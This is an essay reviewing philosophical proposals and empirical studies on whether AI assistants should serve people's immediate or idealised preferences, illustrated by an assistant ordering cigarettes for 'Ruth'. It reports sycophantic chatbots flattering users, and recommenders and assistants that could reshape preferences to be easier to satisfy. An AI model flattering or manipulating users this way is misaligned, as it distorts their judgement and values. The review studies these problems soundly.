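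3. It makes her more like the person she wishes she were.
4. It predicts how she would develop among other people, since Yudkowsky doesn't want the answer to come from someone who decided everything alone in a padded cell.
5. It acts where the predictions agree. Where her future depends on decisions she hasn't made yet, it leaves her options open.
6. It checks which of her desires she wants the procedure to count, and whether she would prefer a different procedure altogether.

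In Yudkowsky's example of the third step, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and the AI predicts that this wish would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, and counts this as a medium-distance prediction. The result is attractive because Fred's ideal is good. The same step would help Huckleberry Finn get rid of his sympathy for Jim, unless the extra knowledge and thought had already changed his mind about slavery.

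Yudkowsky at first gave a person's distant future selves more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Ruth's unimaginably advanced future self would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons she can't understand now. That may not be a reason to fill her life with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky decided that such rules didn't clearly belong in the initial procedure, because they might make that procedure too hard to replace. They still seem sensible for a personal assistant, though forbidding and commanding can be hard to tell apart. For example, an assistant that refuses to buy Ruth's cigarettes is preventing a purchase, but also steering her towards giving up smoking.

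He meant the procedure only as a starting point, good enough to work out what procedure people would prefer. If the predictions were too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. But he acknowledged that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each stable by its own standards. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky imagines people who know everything the AI knows and think as fast as it does, which makes them very different from Ruth.

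*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* objects that the proposal has no theory of what can become wise, or of how that relates to a model of a person. This gap matters more as the reflection gets longer. A model that has learned to imitate Ruth's messages might predict next week's order very well, but then go on sounding like Ruth for a thousand simulated years without learning anything.

### Handing the problem to a simulated person

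The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for specifying a goal by describing how to find it, instead of describing the goal itself. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make this precise. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains the proposal, the designer makes a mathematical model of one human brain, then specifies an environment in which the simulated person spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI adopts whatever utility function that person settles on.

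The designer writes a program that would produce the answer if it ran for an extremely long time. The AI has to estimate that answer, so nobody has to run the simulation. For instance, the AI might be confident that a simulated Ruth would not decide to have her brother killed, long before it could predict her views on opera. It can act on the parts it can predict and learn more about the others.

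Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition makes Ruth more like the person she wants to be, whereas Christiano's procedure gives her time and resources and lets her decide whether to change at all. Christiano would let her deliberate until there was reason to expect that her deliberation had adequately converged. Part of the appeal is that people facing an urgent danger can leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

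Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI. He later accepted that an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that the definition relies on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike real ones.

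Armstrong objects that centuries in an artificial environment could twist someone's values. Social pressure among the simulated people could go wrong, or they could choose a world that looks wonderful on inspection but is terrible to live in. Precautions would help, but nobody could guarantee they would work. He concludes that the outcome can't be the *definition* of a person's values, because we can already describe ways it could be mistaken. This seems right, since if whatever the simulated Ruth chose were correct by definition, it would make no sense to worry that she might go mad.

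### Staying close to ordinary life

Armstrong would rather rely on preferences that people form in or near their ordinary lives. He asks us to compare three claims about a rich person, X:

- If X were poor, X would put spending before saving.
- X says, "If I were poor, I would put saving before spending."
- X says, "If I were poor, I'd have my personal accountant work out the best plan."

The AI can discount the accountant, because poor people don't have one. The choice between the other two is harder. The prediction that X would spend describes a preference X doesn't have and may never have. That preference could also depend on how X became poor, since medical bills might change someone differently than a bad investment would. An AI that could influence how X became poor could choose the preference it would later have to satisfy. But if the AI relies on what X says now, X may become poor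 and be bound by mistaken expectations formed while rich.

Armstrong doesn't choose between them. He wants a synthesis that gives an acceptable result either way, and suggests that an AI should avoid some situations in which it can't tell what a person's preferences are, such as a world of computer copies of people that are similar but not identical to the originals. He doesn't object to unfamiliar technology as such, and would accept a world with spaceships and today's morality.

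This caution is a drawback if today's morality is badly wrong. Yudkowsky wants the reflection to go far enough to discover which normal practices would horrify us later, as slavery horrifies us now. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. An assistant that stayed close to a slave owner's ordinary views might never find out that he would come to be ashamed of them. However, Armstrong's limits don't prevent moral change altogether, because a short conversation can sometimes reveal a doubt that someone already has.

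### What could justify one procedure

Carlsmith asks what could make any of these procedures the right one. A designer could try to justify a procedure by appealing to the person's current attitudes, to the attitudes the person would have after idealisation, or to something other than the person's attitudes.

Full information is the most promising stopping point that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Someone who had it would not be missing any relevant fact. But the facts don't determine how Ruth should weigh a craving against her wish to be free of it, or whether she should decide in a calm mood or a passionate one.

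Requiring full information also doesn't specify the order in which a person should learn it. Suppose Ruth's wish to share the cigarette with her brother has a weight of 4. A memoir about losing a brother would add 3 to it, and a course on self-discipline would persuade her to abandon any wish with a weight below 5. If she reads the memoir first, the wish reaches 7 and survives the course. If she takes the course first, she abandons the wish, and the memoir has nothing to strengthen. Either way, she has read the same book and taken the same course, and nothing in their contents determines which order was correct.

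The designer could let Ruth choose the order and the rest of the procedure. But people have conflicting attitudes about how to reflect, just as they do about smoking. She may believe in sleeping on decisions and also in trusting her first reaction. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting system. Telling them to vote on it using the best system would not help. Others might have no settled view, and might set up their reflection differently depending on the weather or what they had for breakfast.

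Even if Ruth had a settled view, it could be mistaken. If she learned that her favourite method would lead her to stop caring about her brother, she could reasonably doubt the method. Carlsmith thinks we should be able to criticise a way of reflecting for what it would make us give up. A procedure that treated her present attitudes about reflection as final would not allow such criticism.

We can't choose the procedure by asking which one a suitably idealised Ruth would choose, because we need a procedure to work out what the idealised Ruth would choose. We could require only that a procedure *ratify itself*, meaning that the person who comes out of it approves of it, but this test is far too easy to pass, since victims of brainwashing may also approve of what happened to them.

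Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies reviewing every step for a further thousand. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or reviewers for the reviewers, and compares this to a game of naming the largest number. Self-ratification may still be useful as a minimum requirement, since there is something wrong with a procedure if the idealised self it produces rejects it. But many procedures could pass this test, so it can't pick out one of them.

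Carlsmith responds partly by tolerating vagueness. His possible future selves may disagree about much, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake. Where they do disagree, he thinks he has to choose which of them to listen to. He finds it helpful to imagine a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time with unlimited patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is and can't alter its own mind. He trusts this ghost more than "galaxy Joe" because he can still understand it. If the ghost created copies and built a civilisation of strange new minds, his confidence in its values would gradually fade.

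### Insight and manipulation

Carlsmith illustrates the problem of when to stop with an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to them. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. After reading it, the altruist would call the change an insight, but at present they may regard the book as a kind of brainwashing. Full information seems to require that their idealised self has read the novel, but that requirement gives us no way to tell whether the convert has learned something or merely changed.

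Carlsmith credits Carl Shulman with a possible test for manipulation, which is to ask whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could persuade you of anything, your agreement with him means little. The test catches some forms of manipulation, but it also flags people's attachment to whichever town and family they grew up in, which we rarely think of as manipulation. It doesn't catch a novel's influence, which may depend on what the novel says.

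It would help to know how the novel changes its readers. If it made the altruist notice that they mostly gave to charity to impress people, they would have learned something they might want to know even now. If a handsome, selfish hero charmed them, the change would look more like an accident. It also matters who recommended the book. An assistant that can satisfy egoists more easily has an incentive to suggest it, so the convert's approval would be poor evidence that the assistant had acted well.

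In some remaining cases, nobody steered the reader and no single fact explains the change. A cautious designer could have the imagined convert explain the new outlook to the present altruist, and count only the changes that the altruist would then accept. This applies Yudkowsky's rule for friends. It would exclude most brainwashing, but also insights that people can get only from experience. For example, someone who has never had a child might not be persuaded by any description of what it is like. That seems an acceptable loss for an assistant that manages much of Ruth's life, since she can still have the experience herself.

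### Discovering values and choosing them

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, divides a reflection procedure into two parts. The *reflection environment* is what the person has available, such as time, books, experiments and AI advisers. The *reflection strategy* is how they use it, including which questions they ask and when they stop. Gloor prefers an environment that leaves the person in charge and provides flexible help. At the other extreme, a superintelligent adviser could ask a fixed series of yes-or-no questions and assign the person a set of values at the end, like a personality quiz. Such a procedure might reliably avoid fanaticism, but Gloor expects many people would want more understanding and control.

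Gloor says that even a comfortable environment can affect the result of reflection. Someone who thinks about ethics where nobody is suffering may come to care more about designing a perfect future than about present injustices. Gloor doesn't say that this would be a mistake.

A person with a *conservative* strategy protects some of their present convictions while they reflect. With an *open-minded* strategy, they try to learn as much as possible before committing to anything. The two lie on a spectrum, and Gloor thinks either extreme is a bad idea for nearly everyone. An open-minded person has to become more conservative eventually, because reflection can only produce an answer if they settle on one. If there were moral truths, the time to settle would be when the person could see them. Gloor doubts that there are, and thinks reflection would keep requiring difficult judgement calls, however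 much information people had.

This is why Gloor thinks people must choose some values instead of discovering them. He compares moral goals to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and studying the word "fitness" will not show which of them has the right body. Someone who wants to be fit can stay undecided or commit to one kind of training. Similarly, two people who understand all the arguments about doing good may reasonably commit to different versions of it. Gloor accepts that people also make real discoveries when they reflect, such as an implication they had overlooked, and he thinks the truth lies somewhere between choosing values and discovering them.

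One argument for remaining open-minded is that it is safest in case there is an answer to find. If different ways of reflecting all lead to the same conclusion, we would lose something by not reaching it, and if they don't, it may not matter which conclusion we reach. Gloor replies that this is true only for people without firm convictions, because someone already devoted to a cause could abandon it because of the somewhat arbitrary result of a long reflection. Carlsmith agrees that confidence in one's values is a reason to be conservative, but adds that very uncertain people might sensibly be conservative too.

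Ruth is sure that her brother matters to her, but she has never thought much about what she owes to future generations. The assistant could hold her love for her brother fixed and predict where open-minded reflection about future generations would lead her. This is a more useful stopping rule than a set number of years, because it allows long reflection where she has no view and little where she has a settled one. But it relies on her present confidence, and a confident person may have overlooked something. Gloor replies that people also make mistakes while reflecting, so human fallibility is a reason to distrust long reflection as well as present convictions.

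### Whether reflection converges

If all reasonable ways of reflecting led Ruth to the same values, most of these choices would matter much less. Wei Dai considers several possibilities in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* without committing to one. Each person's reflection might converge on values they could call their real ones. Or it might diverge, so that the result depended on whether they had drunk coffee beforehand or on the order in which they met philosophical arguments. He also suggests there may be facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into preferences.

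If such facts exist, convergence is not enough, because someone could reflect badly in a consistent way and reach the same wrong values every time. This supports Wei Dai's case for working out how to do philosophy well before relying on people's own ways of doing it. A thousand extra years would not help someone whose method was poor, and they might use the same method to check their conclusions. Christiano's plan instead leaves the philosophy to the simulated person, at the risk that they will not be good enough at it.

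But if there are no such facts, a theory of good philosophy can't determine which values Ruth should end up with. It might still help her avoid bad arguments. Wei Dai's case is therefore strongest against very long reflection, where errors of method have the most time to accumulate. It is weaker against an assistant that predicts what Ruth would think next week, since she can tell the assistant if its prediction seems wrong.

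In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss convergence across humanity as a whole. They compare a nearly ideal future to a small, distant island, which humanity might reach if most people came to agree on the right moral view and wanted to act on it. They argue against expecting so much agreement, and think partial agreement combined with trade is more likely to succeed. In his summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that people would have to try very hard to find out what is best, even where the answer seemed strange at first.

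People start from different places, so disagreement between them doesn't prove that one person's reflection would diverge. But if there is no independent truth to draw different people together, it is also unclear what would draw together possible future Ruths who had read different books. In the simulations of reflective equilibrium, even a single starting point could lead to several equally good results. As with order effects, the assistant can rely on the conclusions that several predicted paths share. Where the paths differ, it can leave the question open or look for a compromise that each future Ruth could accept.

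### When the assistant changes the person

Ruth will also change in real life, partly because of the assistant. Micah Carroll and colleagues addressed this in their 2024 paper "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions". According to *Constructive Alignment*, they use a model called a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, in which the person's preferences are part of the situation that the AI's actions can alter. An action can then affect both what happens to Ruth and how she will judge it.

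Researchers have found that different existing methods implicitly favour people's preferences at different times. Imitation learning favours the early preferences people show in demonstrations. Training on people's ratings of an AI's answers favours the judgements they make afterwards, and recommender systems often favour whatever engages people at the moment.

To see why the time matters, suppose the assistant could get Ruth interested in opera. By her present preferences, she would score a life with opera at 4 and her life without it at 5. Once she had learned to love opera, she would score them at 9 and 3. If the assistant goes by her present preferences, it will leave her alone, but if it goes by her later ones, it will try to interest her in opera. The same scores could describe getting her hooked on online shopping, so they aren't enough to tell which change would be an improvement.

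Carroll and colleagues also proposed a cautious rule, under which the AI may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to all the preferences in question. This would protect Ruth from the shopping but also rule out the opera, because she currently prefers life without it. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and *Constructive Alignment* argues that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real cases.

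*Constructive Alignment* instead sets several limits on how an AI may pursue a person's well-being. One of them, *reflective endorsement*, requires the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end, to stay below some threshold. This guards against choices that people enjoy now and regret later. But the AI may have helped to form those final preferences, so this limit alone has the same weakness as self-ratification. If Ruth had come to love online shopping, for example, she would be perfectly satisfied, and the limit would not rule out that outcome.

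A second limit, *bounded influence*, is meant to deal with this. At each time *t*, the designer measures the gap between the preferences the person would be expected to have with the AI's policy, *π*, and with a baseline policy, *π*₀:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[*θ*ₜ | *π*], E[*θ*ₜ | *π*₀])

Here *θ*ₜ stands for the person's preferences at time *t*, E for the expected value, and *d* for a measure of distance. The gaps must add up to no more than a budget, *B*, and no single gap may exceed a maximum, *δ*.

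The idea is sensible, but the formula has some odd effects. Suppose the assistant helps Ruth to reduce the weight of her evening craving from 6 to 5, and it stays there. The gap is 1 every week, so this small, lasting improvement uses up 4 of the budget in a month and 52 in a year. An intense craving that the assistant caused for one week might use less of it. The limit on each gap controls the distance from the baseline, although it is supposed to control the speed of change. If *δ* is 2, the assistant may reduce the craving by 2 at once, but it may not reduce it by 1 a week for three weeks. Expected values can also hide large changes. A policy equally likely to increase the craving by 3 or reduce it by 3 would have a gap of zero.

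Choosing the baseline requires a further judgement. Comparing Ruth with how she would be if the assistant did nothing makes sense for preventing manipulation, but *Constructive Alignment* accepts that this baseline is inadequate for addiction, where people may need help to change. In education, the baseline could be what a human tutor would do.

There is a strong philosophical case against simply judging a choice by the later self's preferences. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone in two weeks, and she would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange it for the healthy child she could have had. Her later approval would be sincere and well informed, yet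 it seems a poor reason not to wait.

Pettigrew asks whether such decisions should be guided by the values people have when they choose, the values they will have when they feel the effects, or some combination. He favours a weighted average. Another of his characters, Aneri, is choosing between conservation work, which suits her present values, and the police, which would gradually change her values until that job suited her very slightly better. Suppose she now scores conservation at 8 and the police at 3, and that as a police officer she would score the police at 8.1. If her present values have weight *w*, joining the police scores 3*w* + 8.1(1 − *w*), while conservation scores 8 because it leaves her values as they are. Joining the police scores higher only if *w* is below about 0.02, so even a small weight on her present values is enough to keep her in conservation.

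This works well for Aneri because she would gain so little from the change, but an assistant can look for changes that gain much more. With the earlier scores, getting Ruth interested in opera averages 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), against 5 for leaving her alone, so an assistant that maximised the average should do it unless her present values have at least 80% of the weight. The same is true of online shopping. Such an assistant would have a reason to make Ruth easy to satisfy, so its designer would need to limit its influence as well as set the weights.

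## What experiments show about immediate and considered preferences

Suppose the assistant asks Ruth how many cigarettes she would ideally smoke, and she says one a month, although she orders a packet most Fridays. Her answer has at least three possible explanations. She may wish she wanted fewer, which is a meta-preference. She may have been thinking about the harm to her lungs when she answered but not when she ordered, which would make the answer a better-informed preference. Or she may have said what she thinks a sensible person ought to say, which researchers call a *socially desirable* answer.

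Different checks would help tell these apart. If her answer is better informed, reminding her of the facts just before she shops should change what she orders. If it is a meta-preference, the reminder may have no effect, but she should welcome help sticking to her answer, such as a delay on cigarette orders. If it is mainly for show, the number she gives should go up when she answers anonymously or when her answer has consequences for her.

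### What people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two versions of a news recommender. They first showed 898 people posts about 52 news articles and asked how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They then trained models to predict both answers from how likely a person was to read other articles now or save them for later.

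In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 posts. The system then recommended one of ten further articles, which was the one it predicted they would actually most want to read, the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Participants said whether they would choose the article, but everyone had to read it, so that the later ratings didn't come only from willing readers. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose predicted actual and ideal preferences favoured different articles.

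| Outcome | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (7-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (7-point scale) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (7-point scale) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were less keen to read the ideal-preference article and enjoyed it less, but thought it had done them more good. The difference in their willingness to come back was small.

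The choice of articles probably helped the ideal version, because Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly for the difference between people's actual and ideal ratings of them. In their simulation of recommendations for people in the first study, the ideal version's choices scored almost 15 points higher out of 100 on ideal preference and only about 4 points lower on actual preference. Participants gave up little of what they wanted at the time, so the results don't show what would happen with stronger temptations.

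Khambatta and colleagues define an ideal preference as one the person wants to have, which makes it a meta-preference. But someone could take "ideally" to mean "if I had more time" or "if I were a more serious person". Social desirability is also a problem. The ideal version was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual version was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People who feel they ought to prefer the finance tips may also feel they ought to say that reading them was worthwhile, so the same bias could affect both the prediction and the result. Willingness to pay is harder to explain this way, but nobody had to pay, so a month of real subscriptions would be better evidence.

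The ratings after reading are better informed than the clicks, but only in the sense that they come from people who know what the article says. Nobody asked participants to resolve the conflict between what they wanted and what they would ideally want, as researchers did with conflicts between axioms and lottery choices.

### What people want in their feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the Twitter feeds of 806 users. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. The users then read both sets in a random order and said, for each tweet, whether they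 wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, users valued the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). But they valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their feed.

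Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each user's roughly twenty tweets by keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less abuse of the user's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same. This is some evidence against social desirability bias, since people trying to look fair-minded would probably have rejected attacks on their opponents too.

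The study doesn't show that the answers were *considered*. Participants judged about twenty tweets in a row, without new facts or encouragement to think about their reasons. The third feed could draw only on those tweets, so people who would have welcomed a tweet from a polite opponent may not have had one to choose. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

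In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values those users said they held. They collected the feeds in autumn 2024 and used a language model to judge how strongly each post expressed 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They measured agreement by a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

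The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted. The latter correlation was lower for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Social desirability could explain part of the negative figure. The algorithm demoted posts about caring, and most people like to think of themselves as caring. If they exaggerated this in their answers, the algorithm would look more at odds with their values than it is. But those answers agreed fairly well with the accounts people followed, so exaggeration can't easily explain the gap between the two figures unless people also follow accounts to make a good impression.

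The study also shows that some kinds of behaviour match people's stated values better than others. The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their stated values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People sometimes reply to a post because they object to it, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with cruel posts may get more of them. This explanation is tentative, because the data on users' own engagement came from 149 people and included only about 65 replies. But it suggests that Ruth's assistant could learn something about her considered preferences from her behaviour by giving more weight to a list she writes on a quiet Sunday than to an item she adds in a temper.

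### Flattering answers

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to cite sources, others wanted it to rely on experts, and a few wanted it to offer unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these preferences "top of mind" rather than deeply reflective. The answers averaged 40 words, in a survey of about 20 questions that typically took 13 minutes.

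People seem to reward agreement when they rate a chatbot's answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models in 2025 and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure may not hold for newer models.

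Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

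People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. But they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

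The effect on people's judgement is clear, but the quality ratings are harder to interpret. None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as agreement. In the live chats, the critical version condemned people whatever they had done, even though the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so participants could reasonably have rated it lower for that. The imagined disputes are better evidence, because the critical reply matched the verdict of an online forum and participants still rated the flattering reply higher.

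These ratings are immediate preferences, and the experiments did not measure considered preferences to compare them with. The ratings may rest on a mistake, since participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". If they wanted an impartial opinion and thought they had received one, they were wrong about a fact, much as Ruth was wrong about light smoking. However, participants described the critical version in such terms about as often. After the live chats, the researchers told participants which version they had used but did not ask them to rate it again, which would have shown whether their preference survived the information. Cheng and colleagues suspect that it might not, because people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

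### Conversations people may regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic, or their actions less in line with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for these effects. For instance, a user who asks the AI whether their partner is a bad person and accepts its answer may have adopted a judgement that isn't their own.

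One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest for their potential to disempower the user, from "none" to "severe". The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment.

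In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, users approved more often than usual of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues think this may show a conflict between short-term preferences and long-term empowerment, but they also say that people may have a lasting wish to defer. For example, Ruth, who delegates her shopping, might be just as happy to do so after a year's thought. The severity ratings are also rough. The stronger model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement.

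Some users later expressed regret, which is closer to a considered preference than a rating given on the spot. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They seem to have felt that the message failed to express their values, and not just to have wanted to please the researchers, since they were complaining to the chatbot rather than answering a survey.

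But regret can be distorted too. Many of these messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and the senders might have been happy with the same words if the messages had worked. Most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them went on believing them, so a lack of regret doesn't show that someone would approve on reflection. Researchers could learn more by asking people to rate the same conversation again a month later and comparing those whose messages went well with those whose messages went badly.

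### Asking for values

Clicks and ratings don't record people's reasons. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences mix a person's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. When someone puts their career before their relationships, for example, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from what others expect. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes *thick models of value*, structured representations that separate values from such influences and keep the reasons behind those values.

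In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) had already sketched an interview for finding such values. Edelman treats a value as a kind of *attentional policy*, something a person habitually looks for when choosing. An interview with Ruth might go like this.

1. The interviewer asks what she pays attention to in a particular setting. When her brother visits, she looks for moments when he seems ready to talk.
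2. She describes recent moments of this kind, including ones she let pass.
3. She explains why this is a good thing to look for. If she names a single goal, such as getting him to lend her money, it is probably a means to that goal. If she has many loosely connected reasons and feels there are more, it is probably a value.
4. The interviewer asks whether she would be glad to let a clone do it for her. Ruth would happily send a clone to buy the cigarettes, but she would want to have the conversation herself.

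The second step partly protects against socially desirable answers, since someone who claims a value only because it sounds good should struggle to give examples. A fluent speaker could still invent them. Edelman says the signs of a value almost always occur together, but gives no data. Edelman also accepts that the method favours people who are introspective and articulate.

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman turned this approach into a procedure that a chatbot could run. The chatbot asked participants how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about abortion, and kept asking questions until it could write a short card describing what they thought was worth attending to. Participants then read stories about someone who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Each "yes" added an arrow from the old value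 to the new one, and the arrows together formed a *moral graph*. They tried this with 500 Americans, and about 89% felt the process represented them well.

An arrow is close to a meta-preference because it concerns which value is better to hold. But participants were judging a character in a story, and might not want to make the same change themselves. The word "wiser" also encourages respectable answers. Feeling well represented by a card doesn't show that the card is accurate, since people may like a generous description of themselves, just as they like a chatbot that takes their side. Researchers could test this by asking people, some weeks later, to choose between their own card and an equally flattering one based on someone else's interview.

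Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. They point out, as Gabriel did, that people's preferences can't supply the standard for correcting those preferences. Their approach also needs such a standard, because it counts love and responsibility as values but excludes addictions. Ruth's cigarette with her brother involves both love and addiction, so somebody has to decide how to record it.

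### Dialogue and prediction

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether a dialogue could help a model learn one person's values. In their first study, 21 people taught it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. The participants watched an agent gather apples on a small grid where four agents each owned an orchard.

1. A program sorts examples of the agent's behaviour into groups and picks a typical one from each.
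2. The person says whether each example is respectful, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others they might consider.
4. The person responds to these suggestions, and goes back to the second step if their view has changed.
5. The model looks through new examples for the one it is least sure about and asks the person to explain their view of it. Its uncertainty is 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₀|, where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". If these are 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9, and if they are 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.1.
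6. The model uses the whole conversation to judge further cases.

Participants then labelled 50 cases themselves. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases) was 68%, compared with 59% for a version that received explained examples but no reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one group or another, and the figures were 65% and 53%. But a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels reached 79% in that study, so the dialogue's main advantage there was that it needed only six examples.

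Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences, but it may also have changed those preferences. Several participants revised their idea of respect after the model suggested features they hadn't considered, and seven of the 21 repeated the process. Because participants labelled the cases only after the dialogue, we can't tell whether the model learned what they already thought or persuaded them to think something new. Having them also label the same cases before the dialogue and again a month later would have shown how much their views changed and whether the changes lasted. A second group who reflected without the model's suggestions would help show whether the changes came from the participants' own thinking or from the model.

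An assistant that serves Ruth's idealised preferences has a harder task than Blair and colleagues' model, which was given the person's reflections, because it must predict her conclusions before she reaches them. To test this, researchers could record a model's predictions, let people reflect, and then compare the two. The model would also have to do better than guessing that nobody will change their mind. If people keep 70 of their 100 judgements, that guess is right 70% of the time, so a model that was right 68% of the time might have learned nothing about reflection. The number of the 30 changes that the model predicted, and how often it predicted a change that didn't happen, would be more informative. Participants should not see the predictions until they have finished reflecting, because the predictions could influence their conclusions.

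## Whether the AI should act on the actual or the idealised preference

Suppose the assistant passed such a test and could predict fairly well what Ruth would conclude if she thought for longer. One Friday evening she asks it to order a packet of cigarettes. Her brother isn't visiting, and the assistant is 90% sure that on reflection she would rather not have them. The assistant still has to decide whether to place the order.

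### Three separate questions

Choosing between actual and idealised preferences involves three questions: which preferences determine whether the assistant has served Ruth well, which it should act on this evening, and who chooses between the two kinds when they conflict.

A designer can define success by Ruth's idealised preferences and still have the assistant follow her instructions. Philosophers distinguish a standard of rightness, which specifies what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing actions. A golfer wants a low score but plays better by watching the ball than by thinking about the score. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use this distinction in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* to argue that the preferences an AI collects from people are usually just information about what those people care about. They discuss combining many people's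 preferences, but the point also holds for one person.

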